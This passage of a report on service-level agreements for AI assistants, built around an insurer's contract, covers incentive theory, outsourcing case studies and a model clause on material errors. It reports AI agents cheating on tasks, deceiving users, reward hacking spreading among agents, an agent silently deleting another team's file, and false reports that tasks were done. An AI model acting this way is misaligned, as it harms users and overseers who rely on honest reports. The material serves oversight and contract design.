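Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Ticket closing times are a fair guide to how quickly a help desk solves problems until payment depends on them, which gives the desk a reason to find easier ways of closing tickets than solving the problems.

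Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a measure can do harm even if nobody manipulates it. They considered a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In a simplified version of their model, a supplier puts effort *m* into a measured task and effort *u* into an unmeasured one. It receives a fixed fee *F* and a bonus *b* for each unit of measured effort. Its cost, *C*, depends only on the total effort, so its profit is:

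*F* + *b* × *m* − *C*(*m* + *u*)

An extra unit of effort is equally burdensome to the supplier on either task, but it earns *b* on the measured task and nothing on the other. With any bonus above zero, the supplier therefore puts all its effort into the measured task. Without a bonus, it gains nothing by favouring either task, so if it is willing to do some work for the fixed fee, it can divide that work as the customer wishes. When the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed fee alone can be better for the customer than a fee with a bonus.

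Suppose the insurer's vendor has 200 hours of engineers' time a month. Each hour spent on speed saves the vendor $50 in expected service credits, while an hour spent on accuracy saves it nothing, so it will spend all 200 hours on speed. Raising the speed credit would not help policyholders who get wrong answers, but a credit for errors would if it made each hour of work on accuracy save the vendor more than $50.

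Real suppliers are less extreme than this. They want customers to renew, so neglecting work hurts them later. Different staff may also do the two kinds of work, which makes it harder to shift effort from one to the other. Holmström and Milgrom recommended putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs for this reason. Their result still gives customers a reason to be careful about tying money to speed alone.

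### Full payment for a network that disappointed its users

In 2000 the US Navy hired Electronic Data Systems (EDS) to replace thousands of separate networks and applications with one intranet. The contract grew to ten years and $9.3 billion. The Navy paid for each "seat" (a desktop computer or other device). By June 2006 about 303,000 seats were working. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Information Technology* (2006).

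EDS received the full price for a seat if it met every applicable target at a site where at least half of the planned seats were in use. Otherwise it received 85% of that price. A target counted as met if EDS reached it either in two of the three months before the invoice or in the month of the invoice. EDS could therefore miss its targets for several months and still collect the full price by meeting them in the month of the invoice.

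| | March 2005 | September 2005 | March 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible seats that met the standard for full payment | 96% | 82% | 55% |
| Users whom the Navy counted as satisfied | 75% to 80% | about 80% | 74% |

The measure that determined EDS's pay was a poor guide to what users thought. In March 2005, EDS earned full payment on nearly every eligible seat, but at least a fifth of users were dissatisfied. Over the next year, the share of eligible seats earning full payment fell by 41 percentage points, while satisfaction hardly changed. The payment and satisfaction figures cover different groups, since eligible seats exclude sites in an early stage of installation, but the mismatch is still clear.

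The satisfaction figures themselves overstated how satisfied users were. The Navy counted a user as satisfied if their average score across the questions was at least 5.5 out of 10. In a separate Navy survey, commanders gave an average score of 0.76 on a scale where 0 meant not satisfied, 1 slightly satisfied and 3 extremely satisfied.

Overall figures also hid the worst failures. In March 2006, EDS met its target for resolving users' problems on about 90% of basic seats but only 48% of "mission-critical" ones. One shipyard's commander reported that users waited an average of 2.4 days for a response to inquiries. Staff at shipyards told GAO that opening a document on an old system through the new network sometimes took 45 minutes.

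This case only partly fits the pattern of meeting targets without solving the problem, because EDS missed its help desk targets in 11 of 18 months. Those targets covered how quickly the help desk answered and responded, how many callers gave up, and how many problems it solved on the first call.

GAO mainly criticised the Navy for concentrating on installing seats and measuring contract targets, and never carrying out its own plan for checking whether the programme achieved its purpose. When the auditors asked for such a check, the Navy had met 3 of 20 programme targets, missed 13 and could not determine the result for 4. That count makes the failure look broader than it was, because three of the missed targets were the same one, that 100% of eligible seats should qualify for full payment.

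The Navy replied that the programme was a strategic success with some tactical difficulties. It cited better security, including that no intrusion had given an attacker full control of a system. It also said that the shipyards' complaints lacked data and partly reflected unfamiliarity with the contract. But it accepted the recommendation to look at each target separately and acknowledged that users were less satisfied than they should be.

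### Altered records at a doctors' service

Suppliers sometimes go beyond shifting effort and change the data. Serco, a large British contractor, ran the service that Cornwall's patients used when their doctors' surgeries were closed. Its five-year contract with the local health authority, the primary care trust, was worth about £32 million. After whistleblowers came forward in 2012, Serco's auditors checked all 107,000 interactions recorded from January to June that year. The National Audit Office's *Memorandum on the provision of the out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013) describes what they found.

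Auditors counted 252 changes by two employees that were improper or had no evidence to support them. In 52 cases the employees altered times in the original records, often by only a few seconds, so that a late visit or consultation appeared to meet its time limit. The other 200 changes were in the spreadsheets used for reporting, where the most common method was to blame a missed target on a "patient caused delay" that the evidence contradicted or did not support. This is the same tactic as the service desk's "waiting for customer".

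The changes affected only 0.2% of interactions, but they improved Serco's rating on 7 of the 152 measures it reported. Five went from partial to full compliance, one from failure to partial compliance, and one from failure to full compliance. Very few changes were enough to alter a rating because some categories were small. The service had about 20 emergency appointments a month, so two late ones brought the result down to 90%, below the 95% required for full compliance.

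The trust's internal auditors had missed all this in March 2012, when they compared 80 cases with the original records and concluded that Serco's reports were accurate. Their comparison could not reveal changes to the original records, and nearly all of those changes dated from January to March. The sample was also small. Eighty cases drawn at random from all the interactions would have had only about a 17% chance of including any altered ones.

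England's health regulator noticed another bias. A Serco manager rechecked calls that the system had marked as failures, in case they had met the target, but nobody rechecked the successes. Errors could therefore be corrected only in Serco's favour. In its own small sample, the regulator found two failures that the system had recorded as successes. A vendor that disputed only the answers marked wrong would lower an AI assistant's recorded error rate in the same way.

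Money does not fully explain what happened. The National Audit Office found that the changes did not affect what the trust paid Serco, and the two employees gained nothing financially. They gave no reason for making the changes. However, MPs noted in a UK Parliament committee report that the contract manager did receive a performance-related bonus. Serco later offered to repay £85,000 in performance-related payments for 2012, according to the BBC's *Serco out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall had 'bullying culture'* (2013).

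The timing suggests that pressure contributed to the changes. Changes to the spreadsheets rose from 7 in January to 83 in June, and the service's real performance fell sharply after it introduced a new system in May for assessing calls. A customer therefore can't assume that figures are reliable just because little money depends on them.

After the audit, Serco agreed to give the trust its unamended data, with notes explaining delays that patients had caused. A joint group with direct access to the records began meeting every two weeks to approve the figures. The insurer could ask for the same access to its assistant's conversation records.

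### Missed targets and the purpose of Indiana's contract

In December 2006, Indiana hired IBM to modernise its welfare system under a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. People would apply online or through a call centre instead of meeting a caseworker. The State ended the contract in October 2009, and each side sued the other. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Justice David, 2016) is the Indiana Supreme Court's judgment on whether IBM's failures were serious enough to justify ending the contract.

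IBM had consistently missed its targets for timely processing and had paid the liquidated damages that the contract set. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, IBM argued that it had fulfilled its obligations by paying. The trial court agreed that payment was an alternative way of performing the contract. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the contract expressly kept the State's right to terminate in addition to the damages.

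An AI customer should also check what remedies its contract allows. If the insurer's SLA makes service credits the sole remedy for wrong answers, the vendor can argue that it may give any number of them as long as it pays the credits. A clause that preserves the right to terminate after repeated misses rules out this argument.

The contract was long and detailed, but it had no measures for some problems. In March 2009 the State sent IBM a list of 36 complaints, including long waits at offices, wrongly filed documents and letters that never reached applicants. IBM replied that many of the complaints did not relate to any measure or standard in the contract, though it agreed to work on them. The measures of processing accuracy, which had payments attached, were to apply only once the system was running in every county. IBM had reached 59 of 92 counties when the State ended the contract, so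 the accuracy measures never took effect. An error target for an AI assistant would be just as useless if it applied only after a trial period with no end date.

The courts also had to decide how much weight to give the contract's stated purposes, which included accurate and timely decisions for people who qualified for help. The Court of Appeals treated these purposes as central to the contract. The Supreme Court thought this went too far, because under the contract the purposes could not expand IBM's obligations. But one of the contract's eight standards for judging IBM's work was its effort to help the State achieve those purposes, so they counted as part of that standard.

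The State's satisfaction was another of the eight. Under Indiana law, the test in a commercial contract of this kind is whether a reasonable person in the customer's position would be dissatisfied, so the customer's word alone is not enough. IBM's executives had admitted that the State had reason to be dissatisfied in 2009.

IBM pointed to the recession, floods and an unexpected surge of applications for a new health programme. The Supreme Court gave these no weight. IBM had not requested a contract change to account for the recession or given formal notice of the floods. A vendor whose assistant suddenly faces a different kind of question should use the contract's change procedure while the problem is happening.

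The Indiana Supreme Court (2019) upheld $125 million in direct damages for the State almost ten years after the termination. A broad standard such as purpose or satisfaction can catch failures that the indicators miss, but collecting damages for them may take years of litigation, while a service credit is much smaller and is paid much sooner.

### A quick answer that should have been a refusal

Measures of speed reward the wrong behaviour when the correct response is to refuse a request. The American household products company Clorox sued the IT contractor Cognizant in July 2025, alleging a failure of this kind. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, Cognizant ran Clorox's service desk from 2013 to 2023 and had to verify callers' identities before resetting passwords. Clorox alleges that a criminal posing as an employee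 got past these checks twice in one day in August 2023, just by phoning.

Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes transcripts from the complaint. In one, the caller says he has no password and cannot connect, and the agent offers to provide one. A ransomware attack followed. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* reports that Clorox's claims against Cognizant include breach of contract, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation.

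Cognizant denies responsibility. In CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, a spokesman blames Clorox's own security and says Cognizant reasonably performed a narrow set of help-desk services and did not manage cybersecurity. Clorox asked for a jury trial, and no ruling on its allegations appears to have been reported.

If the call went as Clorox alleges, it would have scored well on the usual measures, because the agent answered, solved the caller's problem in one conversation and presumably left him satisfied. A target for first-call resolution would reward such a call, and only a separate check of whether the agent verified the caller's identity would count it as a failure. An AI assistant that can reset passwords or change policyholders' details needs the same check.

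### Whether better measures would solve the problem

Defenders of SLAs reply that these customers chose bad measures and that the remedy is better ones. The evidence partly supports them. Milner and Olsen criticised one form of call-centre target and proposed others. After the Cornwall scandal, the National Audit Office recommended linking Serco's payments more closely to essential quality standards. GAO wanted the Navy to measure more, by looking at each target separately and checking results against the programme's goals.

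But Holmström and Milgrom's argument still applies when the customer can't measure an important part of the work at an acceptable cost. Stronger incentives for the rest may then make that part worse. Indiana's contract had more than 160 pages plus attachments and used several kinds of standard, yet the state and IBM still disagreed about what IBM had to do. Better measures help most when the customer can check the result it wants without relying on the supplier's records.

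Some consultants and suppliers recommend experience level agreements (XLAs), which set targets for how users experience the service. Typical measures are survey scores and the working time that users lose to IT problems. Measuring lost time would have exposed the trick in the ticket example, because it would have counted 27, 48 and 60 hours. The evidence for XLAs is largely practitioners' accounts of their own projects, which cannot show that the agreement itself caused an improvement. The evidence about surveys from the older contracts is mixed.

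The Navy's contract already included a bonus for user satisfaction. EDS could earn $12.50 a seat if 85% to 90% of users were satisfied, and $25 a seat above that. Satisfaction rose from about 54% in December 2002 to 80% in September 2005, then fell to 74%. It never reached the 85% needed to trigger the bonus. The rise may have had little to do with the bonus, because many other things changed while EDS was building the network.

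In Cornwall, patwas surveys gave good results while the service was performing badly. In one week of August 2012, 86% of the 95 patients who returned a questionnaire rated the service excellent, good or fair, above the 80% target. In July, clinicians had assessed only 60% of urgent calls within the required 20 minutes. Patients may have cared more about other things than speed, and those who replied may have been more satisfied than most. Counting "fair" as a success also made the target easier to meet.

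Satisfaction scores also depend on who is asked. In IBM's annual satisfaction survey in October 2008, a senior Indiana official gave the company mostly nines and tens out of ten. A year later the State ended the contract for poor performance. Welfare applicants waiting for a decision might have given different scores.

A survey, like payment per resolved conversation, misses errors that users don't notice, so the insurer would still need to check the assistant's answers separately.

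## Choosing the behaviours to promise and defining how they are counted

The insurer and the vendor have to agree on what to look for before anyone can check the assistant's answers. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds, although these take a long time to create. Reed Smith's *Contractual considerations* describes the simplest kind, an "accuracy SLA", which promises that the output is accurate a given percentage of the time. That wording doesn't define what counts as one output, what makes it inaccurate or which outputs the parties exclude from the count. Accuracy also may not be the right thing to promise, since an assistant can fail in many other ways.

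### Five tests for a behaviour that can carry a payment

A contract can attach a financial penalty to a behaviour if the behaviour appears in records, happens often enough to be counted, and is judged the same way by different reviewers. The vendor must also be able to control the behaviour, and the customer's loss must grow with the number of occurrences.

The records are the conversation logs, the list of actions that the assistant took in other systems and the documents it retrieved. The evidence so far suggests that most misbehaviour leaves traces in them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects cases in which AI agents overstepped their instructions or deceived their users. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, so routine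 monitoring could have caught every case. But METR could only collect incidents that somebody had noticed, so any that left no trace would be missing.

A monthly rate is useful only for behaviour that happens often. If the assistant makes about 1,000 errors a month, a change in the rate is informative, but if it does something forbidden twice a year, a month without an incident is almost no evidence that the vendor has become more careful. The parties can still set a fixed penalty for each rare event, as long as they can prove it happened.

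Reviewers must agree on what counts, or the payment will depend on who read the answers that month. Cheating is a hard case because definitions of it differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security firm Gray Swan has a wider definition, which includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. Under AISI's definition, a reviewer would first have to decide whether the deletion was outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited by its rules.

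Vendors often have only partial control over a model's behaviour. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and varied only the instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest one, so whoever writes the instructions has a lot of influence. However, eight models passed some tasks by cheating even under the strictest warning, and a warning increased cheating in four models.

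An agent's surroundings can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see a shared record of one another's work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. If the vendor's agents work in a shared workspace that the customer runs, the vendor therefore cannot control some of the causes of cheating.

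The last test is whether more events mean more loss. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model rated 40.7% of them as causing no real damage and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. Even so, a flat payment per incident would be too much for most of these and far too little for a few. The parties can reduce this problem by defining each behaviour narrowly, so that the counted events cause roughly similar losses.

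### Ten candidates

The table applies the tests to an assistant like the insurer's, which mainly answers questions and can also make simple changes, such as updating an address. The ratings are judgements and would differ for other services.

| Behaviour | Shows in records | Often enough for a rate | Reviewers agree | Vendor controls it | Loss grows with count | Suitable promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
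| Material error in an answer | yes | yes | mostly | mostly | yes | monthly rate |
| Claim that the supplied documents do not support | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | monthly rate |
| Wrongful refusal | yes | yes | mostly | yes | yes | monthly rate |
| Failure to hand over to a person | yes | yes | yes, with listed triggers | yes | yes | monthly rate |
| Forbidden tool action | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | sum per event |
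| Leak of personal data | partly | no | mostly | partly | no | process, plus ordinary damages |
| False report that a task is done | yes | depends on the number of tasks | yes | mostly | yes | monthly rate or sum per event |
| Cheating on a task | partly | depends on the task | no | partly | no | process |
| Serving a different model | only in the vendor's or developer's records | no | yes | mostly | no | sum per day |
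| Late notice of a change or incident | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | sum per day |

Material errors are the best choice for the insurer because they cost it money. Unsupported claims are easier to grade, since a reviewer only has to compare the answer with the documents. But an unsupported claim may be true, and an answer that repeats an outdated document is supported but wrong. A vendor may prefer to count unsupported claims because this makes the insurer responsible for every fault in the documents.

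A wrongful refusal occurs when the assistant declines to answer a question it could and should have answered. The insurer needs a target for wrongful refusals as well as for errors, because an assistant that declines more questions will usually make fewer errors. Failure to hand over is easy to judge if the contract lists the triggers, such as a policyholder asking for a person or mentioning a bereavement.

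False reports that a task is done deserve more attention than they get. Suppose the assistant tells a policyholder that it has changed her address, but the insurer's policy system shows no change. The insurer's letters will go to the wrong house until somebody notices. A program can find the mismatch by comparing the assistant's log with the policy system's, with hardly any need for a reviewer's judgement.

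The contract needs a list of forbidden tool actions. Shelkey advises that the service description should set out the workflows an AI system carries out, the decisions it makes, the systems it touches and the guardrails that apply. If the list permits the assistant to read claims but not approve them, one approval in the log is a breach. The vendor can often block the action in software, which is better for both sides than a payment afterwards.

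Leaks of personal data are poorly suited to this kind of contract. They would usually be rare, some would look like ordinary conversations in the log, and the harm from one could be trivial or enormous. The vendor can instead promise precautions, and the insurer can keep its ordinary claim for damages.

Serving a different model and giving late notice cause little loss in themselves, but they make it harder for the insurer to detect or prevent other losses. A daily sum suits both. The notice period should start when the vendor's own records first show the problem, because otherwise the vendor could delay deciding that it had "identified" one.

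### Promises about results and promises about process

A vendor can promise results that the assistant must achieve, such as an error rate, or processes that the vendor must follow, such as testing each new version before release, keeping the conversation logs or reporting incidents within two days.

Process promises are easier to check, and the vendor controls whether it keeps them. But a vendor can keep them and still supply a bad assistant, as with GSA's duty of reasonable efforts. In Kouremetis's tests, the model went on cheating despite being told not to, so a vendor that had promised to give that instruction would have kept its promise.

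Under a results promise, though, the insurer learns of a problem only after the answers have gone out and somebody has graded them, and a rate gives little information about rare events. The two kinds of promise work best together. The vendor pays when the error rate is too high, and it also keeps the logs needed to calculate that rate. The deals Shelkey describes combine accuracy thresholds with duties to fix the system when its output falls short.

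The contract should state that carrying out the promised tests is no defence to a missed error target. Otherwise, the vendor can argue that it did all it agreed to do, and the error target turns into a duty to make reasonable efforts.

### A ready-made list and notation

AgentSLA (Jouneaux and Cabot, November 2025) lists qualities that an SLA for an AI agent might cover and provides a notation for writing the SLA so that software can process it.

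The list, called a quality model, extends ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine main characteristics, including reliability and security. It widens existing entries, for example by placing ethical bias under reliability, and adds autonomy, which concerns how often the agent has to ask the user for information. It also adds two groups, one for the environmental impact of training and running the model, and one for properties of the output that can vary among correct answers, such as conciseness and consistency.

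The notation represents an agreement as a set of guarantee terms. Each term specifies the agent it covers, any conditions that must hold before the promise applies, and one or more objectives that compare a measure with a number. The table shows the published example beside a translation of the insurer's promise.

| Part of a guarantee term | Published example | The insurer's promise |
|---|---|---|
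| Scope | "Agent 1", which runs GPT-4o | the policyholder assistant |
| Qualifying condition | none | the insurer's document on the subject is up to date |
| Measure | time until the first token appears | share of answers with a material error |
| Period | the last ten messages | one month |
| Objective | average below 1 second | at most 2% |

Writing the promise out like this exposes missing parts. It also lets the parties measure drift, which AgentSLA defines as one period's result minus the previous period's. If the insurer's error rate rises from 1.4% in October to 1.9% in November, the vendor meets the target in both months, but the drift is 0.5 percentage points. If the agreement limited drift to 0.3 points, the insurer would be alerted before the vendor missed its main target.

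However, the notation could not yet express the insurer's measure, because users choose from a fixed set and cannot add their own. The nearest available measure is accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions, which treats a wrong office address and a wrong statement about flood cover alike. Some of the listed qualities, including creativity, have no precise measure.

AgentSLA also has no terms for payment, remedies or audits. An agreement can record who supplies each measure, with scores for confidence and reputation, but a reputation score does not give the insurer a right to inspect the vendor's records. The software checks that an agreement is correctly written but does not yet connect to tools that would monitor the agent. Jouneaux and Cabot had discussed the quality model with partners in a research project but had not yet formally tested it in real projects. For now, AgentSLA is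 more useful as a drafting checklist than as a contract.

### What counts as an error

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report on the study, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Only 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

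A looser definition can produce a much higher figure. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reports that nearly a third of the answers in a study published in September were incomplete or outdated. The chatbots and questions may also have differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

The same distinction could decide whether the insurer is owed a penalty. Suppose its reviewers find something inaccurate in 3.5% of answers, and the inaccuracy matters in about 42% of those, as in the October study. The rate of material errors is then about 1.5%. A vendor with a 2% target would owe money if the contract counted every inaccuracy, but not if it counted only those that could mislead.

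### The unit and the denominator

An answer may contain several statements, of which only one is wrong. Suppose the insurer's 50,000 answers contain five factual statements each, and 2,500 of those 250,000 statements are wrong. If each wrong statement is in a different answer, the error rate is 1% when counted by statement and 5% when counted by answer.

Counting whole answers can make even the best models look poor on hard material. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports results for GDP.pdf, a test in which models must combine evidence from long professional documents. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for it. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, did so on 33.2% of tasks. A per-criterion score would have been higher, since a failed task may have missed only one criterion. The whole answer is still the better unit for the insurer,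 because a policyholder who gets one wrong figure may act on it even if the rest of the answer is good.

The choice of denominator can change a rate even more. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" from a test of 6,000 factual questions. The test penalises a wrong guess more than an admission of ignorance, because rewarding only correct answers encourages models to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rate's denominator includes only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and the rate is the share of these on which it guessed wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know.

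| Invented month with 50,000 questions | Before an improvement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48,000 | 48,900 |
| "I don't know" | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 2% | 2% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 91% |

In this example the assistant has learned to answer 900 more questions correctly and makes no more errors than before, yet its hallucination rate has almost doubled. The rate is a fair measure of how a model behaves when it does not know something, but it is a bad basis for the insurer's payment because the insurer's loss depends on the number of wrong answers.

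A very low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that an assistant is useful, because a model that can answer few questions correctly can still score well by declining to answer nearly all the others. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, while much larger models led on accuracy.

Studies of cheating have the same problem. Kouremetis cites an audit that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs from one set of cybersecurity tasks, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. In Kouremetis's own study, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. These figures are not directly comparable because the audits covered different runs and used different methods to detect cheating. Even within Kouremetis's study, the rate depends on the denominator. Models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but 26.1% without cheating, so the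 passes that depended on cheating made up about 15% of all attempts.

### Which version of the system

In the election study, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave wrong or outdated information about voting roughly one time in three. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic raised a different objection, which was that the researchers had done some of the work through its developer interface, the connection programmers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said a separate comparison had found that answers from the interface and the website were comparable.

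The objection was plausible because the two routes to a model have given different answers before. In a 2024 test of several companies' models, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that the consumer versions of Google's Gemini and Meta AI gave stock answers that were not inaccurate, unlike the answers from their developer interfaces. An SLA can prevent this argument by stating which route the measurements must use.

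Settings around a model can matter as much as safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the software around a model, known as a harness, sets which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost $19,000 to produce and the lower one $26,000.

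OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

Both of ARC Prize's scores are correct. The standard setup is the same for every model, so it suits comparisons, and the adapted one is closer to what a careful developer would build. A customer needs the score for the setup it is buying. If a vendor won the insurer's contract with results from one harness and then ran the assistant on a cheaper one, the service could be much worse even with the same model.

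### Why a published score is a poor substitute

The parties might borrow a public measure to avoid the work of writing one, but its reported results can change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% the same afternoon and had restored 4.2% by the next evening. It said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact setup and run. That variation is harmless in a product announcement, but it would determine whether the insurer's vendor had met a 2% target.

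Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for the previous model. OpenAI also reported a large improvement, from 12.2% to 4.2%. The two sources were measuring different things under the same name, so a contract that promised "a hallucination rate below 5%" without naming the test would make a dispute likely. Naming OpenAI's test would not help much, because the two Stanford researchers whom Forlini quotes said the published documentation did not even give the number of test items.

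Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a clearer method. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Two Gemini 4 models whose reports appeared six days apart cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so even a model's family is a weak guide to its cheating rate.

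Differences this large make the tracker useful for choosing a model, but it is less useful for setting a payment. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, but Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true rate could be above or below a 5% target. The scenarios also involve agents working on set tasks, whereas the insurer's assistant mostly explains policies.

### The insurer's clause

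The following invented clause applies these choices to the 2% promise. Separate schedules to the contract would cover how the parties sample and grade answers and what the vendor pays.

1. Promise. In each calendar month, at most 2% of Counted Answers will contain a Material Error.
2. Answer. An Answer is everything the Assistant tells a policyholder in response to one question, including follow-up messages, as it stands when the conversation ends. An Answer with several errors counts once. Greetings and thanks are not Answers.
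3. Counted Answers. All Answers in the month are Counted Answers, including refusals and transfers to a person, except those that clause 6 excludes.
4. Material Error. An Answer contains a Material Error if it states something false about cover, price, an excess, a deadline, a claim or a payment, or misleads by omitting a fact about one of these, and if a reasonable policyholder who relied on it could lose money, cover or a legal right. Reviewers compare the Answer with the policy terms in force at the time. A separate target limits wrongful refusals.
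5. Deployed Configuration. The promise covers the Assistant as policyholders meet it, including the model and its version, settings, instructions, tools, filters and document library. Schedule A lists these, and the Vendor records the date of every change. The parties measure real conversations with policyholders. Results from a test copy or a developer interface do not count.
6. Exclusions. The parties remove an Answer from both the errors and the Counted Answers only if the Vendor shows that (a) a document, instruction or data feed from the Insurer was wrong, and the Answer would have been correct if that material had been correct, or (b) the policyholder deliberately manipulated the Assistant to obtain the error.
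7. Known faults. Clause 6(a) does not apply if the Vendor knew of the fault and had not reported it to the Insurer within two working days.
8. Shared fault. If clause 6(a) applies but a competent assistant would have noticed the fault, the Answer stays in the count as half an error.
9. Third parties. The Vendor bears errors that arise from a model, tool or service it obtains from another firm, including after a change it did not choose. The Insurer bears them only if it insisted on that product after the Vendor had objected in writing and supplied test results.

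Suppose the insurer raised the excess on its home policy from $500 to $750. The table shows how the clause would treat some typical answers.

| What happened | How the clause counts it |
|---|---|
| The assistant says the policy covers floods, and it does not | one error |
| It misspells the policyholder's name | no error |
| It gives the excess as $500 because the library holds only the old document | excluded |
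| The same, but the vendor had noticed the old document a week earlier and kept quiet | one error |
| It gives $500 although the library holds both documents, and does not mention the conflict | half an error |
| It gives $50 after misreading the old document | one error |
| It confuses two policies after the developer updates the model | one error |

In clause 2, a question and its follow-up messages count as one answer, so the vendor gains nothing when the assistant asks needless clarifying questions. If every message counted separately, adding three harmless messages for each error would lower the error rate. Judging the answer at the end of the conversation also lets the assistant correct itself, which the insurer should want.

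The exclusion for the insurer's faults is narrow because the insurer's material goes into nearly every answer. Reed Smith acknowledges that an accuracy promise can be hard on a vendor whose customer supplies poor data. In its example, a customer's data describes all cows as brown, so the model classifies a black-and-white cow as some other animal. But it also thinks the vendor should keep training the model to know that cows come in several colours. For the same reason, clause 8 makes the vendor share the cost of faults that a good assistant would catch.

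Clause 6(a) requires the vendor to show what would have happened with a correct document. The vendor can do this by correcting the document and asking the assistant the same question again. It should ask several times, because answers vary between runs. If the assistant still gets the excess wrong in half of the runs, the document was not the only problem.

The half-error rule is crude, but it avoids arguments about percentages of blame for every answer. It can also determine whether the vendor owes a payment. Suppose reviewers find 1,200 material errors in 50,000 answers. The insurer's documents alone caused 200, the vendor alone caused 900, and both sides contributed to 100. Removing the 200 leaves 49,800 counted answers. If each shared error counts as a half, the rate is 950 out of 49,800, or 1.91%, and the vendor has met its target. If shared errors counted in full, the rate would be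 2.01% and the vendor would owe a payment.

Vendors are likely to resist clause 9 for the same reasons that GSA's contractors gave, but they have more influence over the choice of model than the insurer does. A vendor could reasonably ask for a short period of relief when a developer withdraws a model without warning, but it has a weaker case when it receives two months' notice.

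## Sampling, scoring and setting the breach threshold

Reviewers have to find the material errors that the insurer's clause defines. At five minutes an answer, reading all 50,000 answers would take about 4,200 hours a month, the work of 26 full-time reviewers. Reading a random sample of 1,000 takes 83 hours. But a sample's error rate can differ by chance from the rate across all the answers, and reviewers make mistakes. The breach threshold, the measured result at which the contract treats the target as missed, has to allow for both.

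### Drawing the sample

Neither party should be able to predict which answers the reviewers will read. Drawing a simple random sample after the month ends ensures this, but it gives little information about small topics. If a tenth of the questions concern claims, a sample of 1,000 answers will include only about 100 on that topic.

The insurer can sample answers about claims more heavily and reweight the results afterwards. Suppose reviewers find 30 errors in 500 answers about claims and 7 errors in 500 other answers. The raw error rate is 37 in 1,000, or 3.7%. But only a tenth of all questions are about claims, so the estimated overall rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1.4%, or 1.86%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest reweights its samples in this way. Each day the company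 estimates what share of views went to content that broke its rules, and it samples popular and risky-looking content more heavily.

The insurer may also want to test whatever looks weak, which is a good way to find bad answers. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that cases chosen for their difficulty cannot be used to measure average performance. Errors found this way should go to the vendor for repair but not count towards the monthly error rate.

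### How often chance decides the month

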